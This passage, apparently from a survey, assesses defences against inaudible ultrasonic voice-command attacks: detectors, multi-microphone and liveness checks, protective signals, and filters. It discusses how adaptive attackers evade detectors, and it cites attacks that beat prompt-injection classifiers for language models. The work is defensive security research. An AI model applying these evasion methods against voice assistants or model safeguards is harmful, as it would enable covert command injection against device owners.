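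An attacker who uses ultrasound has much less control than this example assumes. The signal passes through a speaker, a room and a microphone that distorts it, and the recogniser must still be able to transcribe the result. If the attacker could reliably control only one cell in ten, the score would move by about 0.4. Researchers have to measure, for each detector, how much control the attacker keeps over the recorded signal.

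Li, Zeng and colleagues expect that an informed attacker could get past machine-learning detectors, including Li and colleagues' NormDetect, but they believe the attacker's signal would then work on fewer of the owner's utterances. Four of the six researchers helped to design NormDetect, so they know it well, but they didn't test either belief. NormDetect could still miss rare signals that an attacker might find by searching, even though its average AUC over a collection of recordings is high.

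### MicGuard's argument from unavoidable distortion

Liu and colleagues take the opposite view of MicGuard. They imagine an attacker with full knowledge of the system who crafts signals against it, and conclude that such an attack "would still fail in practice" because injection inevitably leaves disorganised patterns in the recording. They report no experiment with crafted signals. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

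1. Every injection that works distorts the recording.
2. The distortion makes the spectrum more disordered than that of ordinary audio.
3. An attacker can't design a signal that avoids most of this disorder.
4. MicGuard flags every recording in which the disorder remains.

The claim that ultrasonic attacks leave some distortion is well supported, because the square law produces the by-product along with the command. MicGuard's own derivation is weaker because it represents stray capacitance and inductance as a factor that multiplies each frequency. Such a factor can make some frequencies louder than others, but it can't create new ones, so it doesn't explain the harmonics that Liu and colleagues attribute to it. Elsewhere they describe the $m^2$ term as weak enough to ignore. A smoothly varying laser should leave little or no by-product.

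Distortion can also be orderly. The harmonics of a 200 Hz voice lie at multiples of 200 Hz. Squaring the voice produces the sums and differences of these frequencies, which are also multiples of 200 Hz. Roy and colleagues likewise observe that, in speech generally, the by-products of harmonics land on other harmonics. The disorder that MicGuard detects must therefore come largely from something else, such as noise or an uneven response to ultrasound. Its higher entropy values for attacks are solid evidence that the recordings contained disorder, but they don't explain why an attack would have to produce it.

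The third premise is about signals that nobody has tried. MicGuard did well when Liu and colleagues varied the power, position and content of attacks, so a simple change is less likely to remove the disorder. They also injected artificial noise to see whether any would get through "by accident", and it rarely did. But an adaptive attacker would search for signals with low suspicion scores, and none of the 333,655 attack recordings came from such a search.

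MicGuard's own results contradict the last premise. If disorder is inevitable, the roughly 2,000 attacks that it accepted all contained it, and the detector passed them anyway. Suppose each new variation of an attack independently had a 0.60% chance of passing, which is MicGuard's reported miss rate. The chance that at least one of 100 variations would pass is

$$1 - 0.994^{100} \approx 45\%.$$

An attacker could make those attempts on a phone bought for the purpose, where failures would have no consequences. A variation that succeeded there might still fail on the victim's phone.

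MicGuard may still prove hard to fool, though only an experiment could show this. Its entropy calculation discards a lot of detail that an attacker could otherwise manipulate, and the attacker also faces the recognition and path constraints. It might even catch the non-speech signals that got past LipRead, since it did well on injected noise.

### Experience with other detectors

Confident arguments of this kind have failed many times. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published methods for protecting classifiers against deliberately altered inputs, most of them for images, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then almost every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen, reducing most of them to the accuracy of an unprotected classifier.

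They needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it. Others had searched for signals that scored well on a measure only loosely related to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. When an attack fails for either reason, a weak defence looks strong.

The same pattern appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four were separate classifiers that screen text for malicious instructions, so they are the most similar to an ultrasonic detector. An automated search that used the classifier's score as feedback succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth. The 2025 tests with re-recorded clips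 showed that detectors of synthetic speech are also fragile.

None of these percentages transfers directly to ultrasound, because someone attacking a language model chooses every character it receives, whereas the room and microphone alter everything an ultrasonic attacker sends. The comparison is better evidence about testing detectors. In all these fields, low error rates on a fixed set of attacks did not predict how well a defence worked against someone who had studied it and tried to beat it.

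### Possible replies

Adversarial training is the most direct reply. The developer repeatedly searches for attacks that fool the current detector and trains it on them:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over commands of} \; \max_{x \in A} \; \text{loss}\big(\theta, R(x)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights and $A$ for the attacks that the search considers. The inner search has to run again as the detector changes. Training once on a fixed set of attacks gives much less protection. One language-model defence trained in that way had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard test, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. A weak search can even do harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

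For ultrasonic attacks, the inner search would need a simulator like Intel's, since nobody can record millions of intermediate signals over the air. The detector would then learn to resist attacks that work in the simulator, but it could miss real ones if the simulator is inaccurate. A normal-only detector can't use the method in this form, because it would have to train on attacks.

Randomising the detector, for instance by varying its windows or filters each time, makes it less predictable. An attacker can respond by designing a signal that works on average over the random settings, a standard technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Ultrasonic attackers already have to allow for random variation in the signal's path, and the attack by Li, Zeng and colleagues also had to work whatever the owner was saying. One of its signals silenced the owner's speech in 27,531 utterances that were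 not used to design it. Randomness also helps an attacker who keeps trying. If a signal passes 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, so the device would need to limit retries.

Ensembles combine several detectors and reject a command if any of them flags it. If LipRead misses 2% of attacks and MicGuard 0.6%, the pair would miss 0.012%, provided that their mistakes were independent. An adaptive attacker looks for signals that fool both, so that figure no longer holds. The false alarm rates nearly add up, to about 5% if LipRead's is about 4% and MicGuard's 0.9%. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors didn't stop their attacks. An ensemble is more promising when evading one member makes another harder to evade, as with LipRead's correlation and low-frequency energy, or when its members use different physical evidence, such as the signal from a second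 microphone.

Secrecy can make a detector harder to attack, but a detector on millions of phones is difficult to keep secret. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden prompt, and succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% once they did. Hiding the suspicion score is still worthwhile because it denies the attacker feedback on failed attempts. MicGuard's image network and training recordings are both public, so it would have few secrets to protect.

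### What a convincing test would require

A test can't prove that a detector is robust. As Nasr and colleagues put it, it can at most fail to show that the detector is broken, and that result is informative only if the testers tried hard to break it. The developers should finalize the whole detector, including its threshold, before the test begins, and state the false-alarm rate at that threshold on varied ordinary speech. Otherwise they could make the detector look robust by letting it reject almost everything.

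A separate team should then receive the code, the weights and enough time to design attacks specifically for this detector. The team should include people who search for attacks by hand. On a selected set of defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Repeating the test with the team seeing only the detector's scores, and then only its decisions, would show how much protection a manufacturer gains by withholding information.

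The team also needs to show that its attack methods work. It could remove the audibility limit, or feed altered recordings directly into the detector. If the attack still fails, the search is probably faulty. If it succeeds with direct input but fails over the air, the physical path is protecting the detector, and the team can study how that protection changes with the phone, the room and the distance.

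An attack should count as successful only if a single transmission passes the detector's fixed threshold, makes the real assistant carry out the command, and goes unheard by listeners in the room, and if the result repeats at other positions and on another phone of the same model. If a study reports these results separately, readers can't tell whether any signal met all four requirements.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that testers who try several attacks count an example against the detector if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first five of ten commands and another on the last five. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on all ten, so the detector's score should be 0%, not 50%.

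If the team fails on 300 independently chosen commands, the success rate of its methods on similar commands is probably below 1%. This figure applies only to that team and budget. The test report should give the number of attempts and the computing time, so others can judge whether a more determined attacker might do better. Any later change to the detector requires a new search.

Publishing working signals would put existing devices at risk. The team could instead give them privately to the manufacturer and publish the success rates, the false-alarm rate and the detector's code so that other groups could repeat the search. MicGuard would be a good detector to test first, because the team could start with the attacks it already misses and check whether they can be made to pass again on a second phone.

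## Adding microphones, sensors or hardware filters

The detectors described so far examine one channel of audio, which an attacker who knows the detector can try to manipulate. Other evidence is harder to manipulate. An attacker with one ultrasonic speaker has little control over how loud the sound is on each side of a device, and no sound can change what a camera records. A filter in front of the microphone can also weaken the ultrasound before anything distorts it. These defences need extra microphones, another sensor or new hardware, and some need the device to emit its own ultrasound.

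### Comparing loudness around the device

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compares how loud a command is at several microphones on the same device. The researchers, three of whom had also worked on *DolphinAttack*, had found that amplitude skew, one of LipRead's three measurements, worked on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or an iPhone SE. They therefore wanted evidence that doesn't depend on a particular microphone's characteristics.

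They start from the fact that ultrasound weakens faster with distance than speech does, partly because air absorbs more of it. But at 40 kHz, air absorbs only about 1 dB per metre, or 0.1 dB across a 10 cm device. In a short abstract on the same method, Zhang and Ji attribute the differences mainly to the device's own body, which blocks the sound. Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 cm, so it reaches every side of a 10 cm wide smart speaker at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, and the speaker casts an acoustic shadow. In the EarArray team's simulation, almost no ultrasound reached the far side.

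The square law doubles the contrast in decibels, so if the ultrasound is 10 dB weaker in the shadow, the demodulated speech there is 20 dB weaker. The derivation in *EarArray* leaves out this doubling and so understates the effect. The doubling also applies to the weakening of sound as it spreads. If a source is 30 cm from the centre of the device, with the nearest microphone 25 cm away and the farthest 35 cm, the levels at those two microphones differ by 2.9 dB for speech and 5.8 dB for an attack. At 3 metres the differences shrink to 0.3 and 0.6 dB, so a distant attack has to be detected almost entirely by its shadow.

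EarArray first removes everything outside 50–2,000 Hz, cuts the recording into windows of 0.4 seconds and discards those without speech. It then calculates the power $P_i$ at each microphone and three features:

- the range, $\max P_i - \min P_i$;
- the standard deviation of the $P_i$;
- the correlation between the spectra of the two microphones that differ most in energy.

The third feature uses spectra because the sound reaches the microphones at different times, which would disturb a comparison of waveforms. A support vector machine trained on labelled examples then classifies the sound. EarArray filters out everything below 50 Hz, including the low-frequency energy that LipRead depends on.

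In a preliminary test with a 500 Hz tone, the team measured how much the power varied across five microphones. At 30 cm, the variance measure was between 0.17 and 0.5 for audible sound and between 0.65 and 1 for ultrasound. At greater distances the ranges overlapped slightly, so this measure alone would not have distinguished audible sound from ultrasound in every case.

### How far EarArray's results carry

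Zhang and colleagues built their own test devices because they could not access the separate microphone channels on commercial ones. One was a cylinder with one microphone on top and four around the side, and the other was a phone-sized block with three. Ordinary apps cannot access the separate channels either, although a phone's built-in assistant can use several microphones, so in practice the manufacturer would have to install EarArray.

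Microphone position also matters. Many phones have microphones on different sides, but the smart speakers that the team surveyed have them all on the top surface, where the shadow may be less distinct. One of these speakers, the Google Home, has only two microphones, and EarArray needs at least three. Whether EarArray needs extra hardware therefore depends on the device. The team says it needs none, while *SUAD*, by Liu and colleagues, lists it among defences that require dedicated hardware.

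For the main tests, 25 volunteers aged 20 to 29 recorded five commands. The team played the recordings through a small Bluetooth loudspeaker to produce ordinary samples, and on carriers of 25, 32 and 40 kHz to produce attack samples. Using loudspeakers for both classes keeps the classifier from learning to recognise a loudspeaker, but it leaves the false-alarm rate for live human speech unknown.

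| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Most conditions, five microphones | About 99% accuracy |
| 40 kHz carrier, the easiest of three | 99.14% accuracy |
| Phone-sized block, 90 cm away | At least 96.8% accuracy |
| Device near two walls | 97.8–100% accuracy |
| Two ultrasonic speakers on opposite sides | 91.1% accuracy; 85.7% of attacks caught |
| Direction of the attacker, by quadrant | 100%, 100%, 97.89% and 100% |

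The 2021 conference paper on EarArray already reports the two figures usually quoted for it, 99% for detection and 97.89% for direction. The direction figure is for the worst quadrant, and the average over all four is 99.5%. Finding the direction was a fairly easy task, however, because the attacks came from 60 cm away and the program, which picks the loudest microphone, only has to report one of four directions.

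The detection tests covered distances from 30 cm to 3 metres, though the attack was too weak to succeed at 3 metres. The AUC was 0.99 with 0.4-second windows but 0.96 with 0.6-second windows, which is hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which accuracy was above 99% for all windows longer than 0.4 seconds.

The method also depends more on hardware than the paper suggests. One of the five microphones was less sensitive than the others, which slightly raised the false-alarm rate at two angles. A manufacturer could correct this by calibrating each microphone, but the correction would no longer hold if dust later blocked one of the openings.

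EarArray missed more attacks when background noise was loud. The most effective evasion placed the device halfway between two speakers facing each other, so that each speaker's sound reached the side of the device shadowed from the other. EarArray still caught six out of seven of these attacks. This setup is a burden for the attacker, who has to hide equipment in two places and match the speakers' levels, but the team did not test three or four speakers.

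### Letting a network use every channel

*Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems with Microphone Array* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes a single neural network that uses several microphones and is meant to detect replayed and synthetic speech, disguised commands, adversarial examples and inaudible attacks. Its input is a magnitude and a phase spectrogram from each microphone channel, so it can compare arrival times as well as loudness.

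Arrival times probably help less against ultrasound than against other attacks. Changes in an ultrasonic carrier's amplitude travel through air at the same speed as audible speech, so the demodulated command reaches each microphone with about the same delay as a voice from that position. The phases can reveal where a sound came from or how large its source was, but the shadow should mainly affect the magnitudes.

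Rooms are a bigger problem for a network that learns from spatial patterns, because every room reflects sound differently. Meng, Li and colleagues note in *Privacy-preserving Liveness Detection for Securing Smart Voice Interfaces* that changes in the environment degrade some existing detectors of this general type. Li, Shi and colleagues use unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains the network on labelled recordings from familiar rooms together with unlabelled ones from a new room. The owner doesn't have to stage attacks at home, but the system still needs some audio recorded there.

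The lowest reported equal error rate (EER) is 6.6%, and it rises only slightly, to 8.8%, in new acoustic environments. Both rates are high, since an 8.8% false-alarm rate would reject nearly two of a household's 20 daily commands. Neither rate is specific to ultrasonic attacks, so they can't be compared directly with EarArray's.

### Testing for a living speaker

A liveness test checks whether a sound came from a person or a machine. *Void* does this with 97 features of the power spectrum and a single classifier, using ordinary one-channel audio. Its designers built it to catch replayed recordings, but they report that it also detected 100% of inaudible commands.

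Void's detection rate fell to 86.3% when the attacker adjusted the balance of frequencies in a replayed recording to make it resemble a live voice. An ultrasonic attacker might try the same adjustment, but with less control over the result. Void also had an EER of 11.6% on a public collection with 25 recording devices, compared with 0.3% on a collection with 12, although the two collections differed in other ways as well.

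Void and an ultrasonic detector check for different things, but they use the same recording, so an attacker who can shape that recording can try to evade both at once.

### Answering ultrasound with ultrasound

Some defences interfere with the attack as well as detecting it. *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2019) proposes active cancellation, usually called AIC. A transmitter near the device emits an inaudible "guard" signal that helps to detect and neutralise the attack.

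Later accounts of the mechanism differ. The EarArray team describes an inverted ultrasonic wave that cancels the attack. Doing this in the air would require extraordinary precision, because a 40 kHz wave is only 8.6 mm long. If the path of the inverted wave were wrong by 1 mm, 72% of the original pressure would remain. Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software doing the neutralising, which the square law makes more plausible. Let $a = (1+m)\cos 2\pi f t$ be the attack and $g = G\cos 2\pi f_g t$ the guard signal. The microphone squares their sum:

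$$(a+g)^2 = a^2 + 2ag + g^2.$$

The $a^2$ term contains the injected command. The $2ag$ term contains a copy of the attacker's whole signal, shifted to the difference between the attack and guard frequencies. With a 40 kHz attack and a 25 kHz guard signal, the copy lies around 15 kHz, which a recording sampled at 48 kHz can capture. Software could then use the copy to work out what the attacker sent and subtract the injected command from the recording.

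A single guard tone would not cover every attack. A 27 kHz carrier would put the copy at 2 kHz, where it would overlap the speech, and a carrier above about 50 kHz would put it beyond the microphone's filter. The software also needs the audio before the device reduces it to 16,000 samples a second. The transmitter has to run all the time, and EarArray warns of headaches, nausea, hearing loss and distress to pets. One of the paper's references is a study of occupational exposure, so the risk from a weak transmitter at home is unclear.

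#### SUAD's protective signal

In *SUAD*, Liu and colleagues use the phone's loudspeaker, instead of a separate transmitter, to continuously play a protective signal on an 18 kHz carrier. When an attack arrives, the microphone mixes the two signals, garbling the injected command so that the assistant doesn't recognise it. When only the owner is speaking, the protective signal should remain at 18 kHz, outside the band that the recogniser uses.

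The signal is a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed disturbance that makes a speech recogniser fail on many different inputs. Liu and colleagues designed it by simulating attacks with varying start times and carrier frequencies, and adjusting the disturbance until the recogniser got more than 70% of the characters wrong.

Against attacks from 50 cm away, the defence blocked over 98% of attempts for each of three attack methods, and the owner's activation phrase still worked. It also blocked over 98% of the 100 attempts at each carrier frequency tested. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the defence's true failure rate could still be as high as 4.7%.

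The square law doesn't fully explain why the defence works so well. It puts the mixed signal at the difference between the two carrier frequencies. That is 3 kHz for a 21 kHz attack, in the middle of the speech band, but 22 kHz for a 40 kHz attack, which is too high to ever reach a recogniser. The team's equations omit this shift. Yet the defence's measured success rose slightly with the attack's carrier frequency, so other distortion may contribute, and the highest carrier frequencies should be tested separately.

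An attacker closer than 50 cm, or with a stronger speaker, might succeed more often, because the injected command grows with the square of the attack's sound pressure, while the interfering mixed signal grows only in proportion to it. Doubling the pressure therefore halves the interference relative to the command.

Liu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence. The phone repeats the same protective signal, so an attacker could record it and optimise a command to survive it. They tested whether an attack could wake the assistant, but not whether a command injected just after the owner has woken it would succeed. The defence raises no alarm, so the owner would not learn that anyone had tried. Many children can hear sound at 18 kHz, so the signal is not silent for everybody.

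### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

The most direct solution is a microphone that suppresses ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *DolphinAttack*, alongside their classifier. They also proposed a module inside the microphone that would look for a modulated ultrasonic signal and cancel the speech it produces. Guan and colleagues consider both defences difficult to implement in commercial products.

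A filter outside the microphone avoids redesigning the chip. Ning and colleagues use an acoustic metamaterial for this in *MetaGuardian*. It acts on the sound before it reaches the membrane, so it doesn't matter which component causes the distortion. In *EarArray*, Zhang and colleagues suggest the simpler option of turning the membrane away from the opening, so that ultrasound has to bend around a corner to reach it.

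Even a modest filter would help. Because of the square law, weakening the ultrasound by 10 dB makes the demodulated command 20 dB fainter. To compensate, the attacker would have to transmit with ten times the power or cut the distance to about a third. At the same power, the longest range in the DolphinAttack tests would shrink from 175 cm to about 55 cm.

A filter is unlikely to stop every attack. Near-ultrasound at 17 kHz is hard to block without also weakening the highest audible frequencies, which matter for music and video but not for voice commands. Electromagnetic attacks don't enter through the microphone opening, so a filter there doesn't block them. But a filter has no detection threshold, so it causes no false alarms, and an attacker who knows how it works still has to use more power or find a frequency that the filter passes.

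### Checking a command against the road

A car can compare a command with its camera images. Guan and colleagues trained neural networks to check whether a spoken word matches a traffic sign. The word "stop" counts as normal near a stop sign and as an attack near a right-turn sign.

One experiment paired recordings of "go", "left", "right" and "stop" from a public collection with 1,200 photographs of German signs. The simplest network reached 98.1% accuracy in the test without attacks and 89.2% in the test with mismatched pairs. The experiment included no ultrasound recordings, so it shows that a network can match words with signs but not that it can recognise an ultrasonic attack.

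This is useful because even a perfect imitation of speech fails if the command makes no sense on that road. But even a perfect checker would accept a command that matches the sign. An injected word picked at random from the four would match a quarter of the time. An attacker can also choose a matching command deliberately. In the scenario that Guan and colleagues describe, the attacker follows in another car and could read the sign. Most real commands, such as requests for music or a phone call, have no matching sign, so the check could cover only a few driving commands. Guan and colleagues add that errors in interpreting the camera image would cause false alarms.

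The defences make very different demands on equipment that people already own:

| Defence | Role | What an existing device would need |
|---|---|---|
| EarArray | Detects | Three or more microphones facing different ways, with access to each channel |
| Multichannel network | Detects | A microphone array, access to each channel, and audio from the new room |
| Void | Detects | New software |
| AIC | Detects and cancels | A separate ultrasonic transmitter |
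| SUAD's protective signal | Prevents | New software and a loudspeaker that can play 18 kHz |
| Microphone that rejects ultrasound | Prevents | A new microphone or a cover for the old one |
| Camera check | Detects | A camera, and a processor that can run the network |

### Two checks instead of one

Suppose a manufacturer adds EarArray to a device that already runs MicGuard, and the device rejects a command if either detector flags it. MicGuard misses 0.60% of attacks and rejects 0.90% of ordinary commands. Assume EarArray misses 1% of attacks and rejects 1% of ordinary commands, roughly in line with its 99% accuracy.

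Out of 10,000 attacks, MicGuard misses 60. What matters next is how many of those 60 EarArray also misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{MicGuard misses}) \times P(\text{EarArray misses, given that MicGuard missed}).$$

Multiplying the two overall miss rates is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that EarArray's miss rate is still 1% on the attacks that the other detector misses. On average, 0.6 attacks in 10,000 would then get past both, a rate of 0.006%. At the other extreme, all 60 attacks that the other detector misses could be among the 100 that EarArray misses, and adding EarArray would catch no additional attacks.

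Background noise shows how a shared difficulty breaks the assumption. Suppose 9,000 of the attacks take place in quiet rooms, where neither detector misses any, and 1,000 in noisy ones, where MicGuard misses 6% and EarArray 10%. The overall miss rates are still 0.6% and 1%. Even if their errors are independent within the noisy rooms, the number of attacks that both miss is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.06 \times 0.10 = 6,$$

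ten times what multiplying the overall rates predicts. The noise figures are invented, but the shared weakness is plausible, since noise made both detectors perform worse in their own tests. An attacker can also wait for noise. In a noisy room, 0.6% of attacks would pass the pair, which is the rate at which MicGuard alone misses attacks overall.

Attackers can also target one of the two detectors. Placing two ultrasonic speakers on opposite sides of the device raises EarArray's miss rate to 14.3%. If MicGuard is unaffected and the errors are otherwise independent, the pair would miss 0.086% of attacks, which is 14 times the original estimate but still clearly better than MicGuard alone.

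Adding the second check causes more false alarms. If the two checks' false alarms are independent, the pair rejects 1.89% of ordinary commands, so a household that gives 20 commands a day has one rejected about every two and a half days instead of every five or six. MicGuard alone would also miss fewer attacks if its threshold allowed 1.89% false alarms. A fair comparison therefore sets MicGuard alone and the pair to the same total false-alarm rate before counting misses.

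Adding a second classifier that used another standard set of speech features lowered *Void*'s EER on the public collection only from 11.6% to 8.7%. A single deep-learning detector had already reached 7.4%. Both of the combined classifiers analysed the same recording, so they may often have failed on the same clips.

Nobody can calculate the joint miss rate of MicGuard and EarArray from their published results, because the two teams used different devices and recordings. Confirming a rate of 0.006% would take about 50,000 attacks, with none getting past both detectors. Researchers could instead start with the roughly 2,000 attacks that MicGuard missed, repeat them on a device with several microphones, and run EarArray on the ones that MicGuard misses again. If EarArray caught 300 out of 300, its miss rate on attacks that MicGuard misses would probably be below 1%, at least for attackers who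 aren't trying to fool both.
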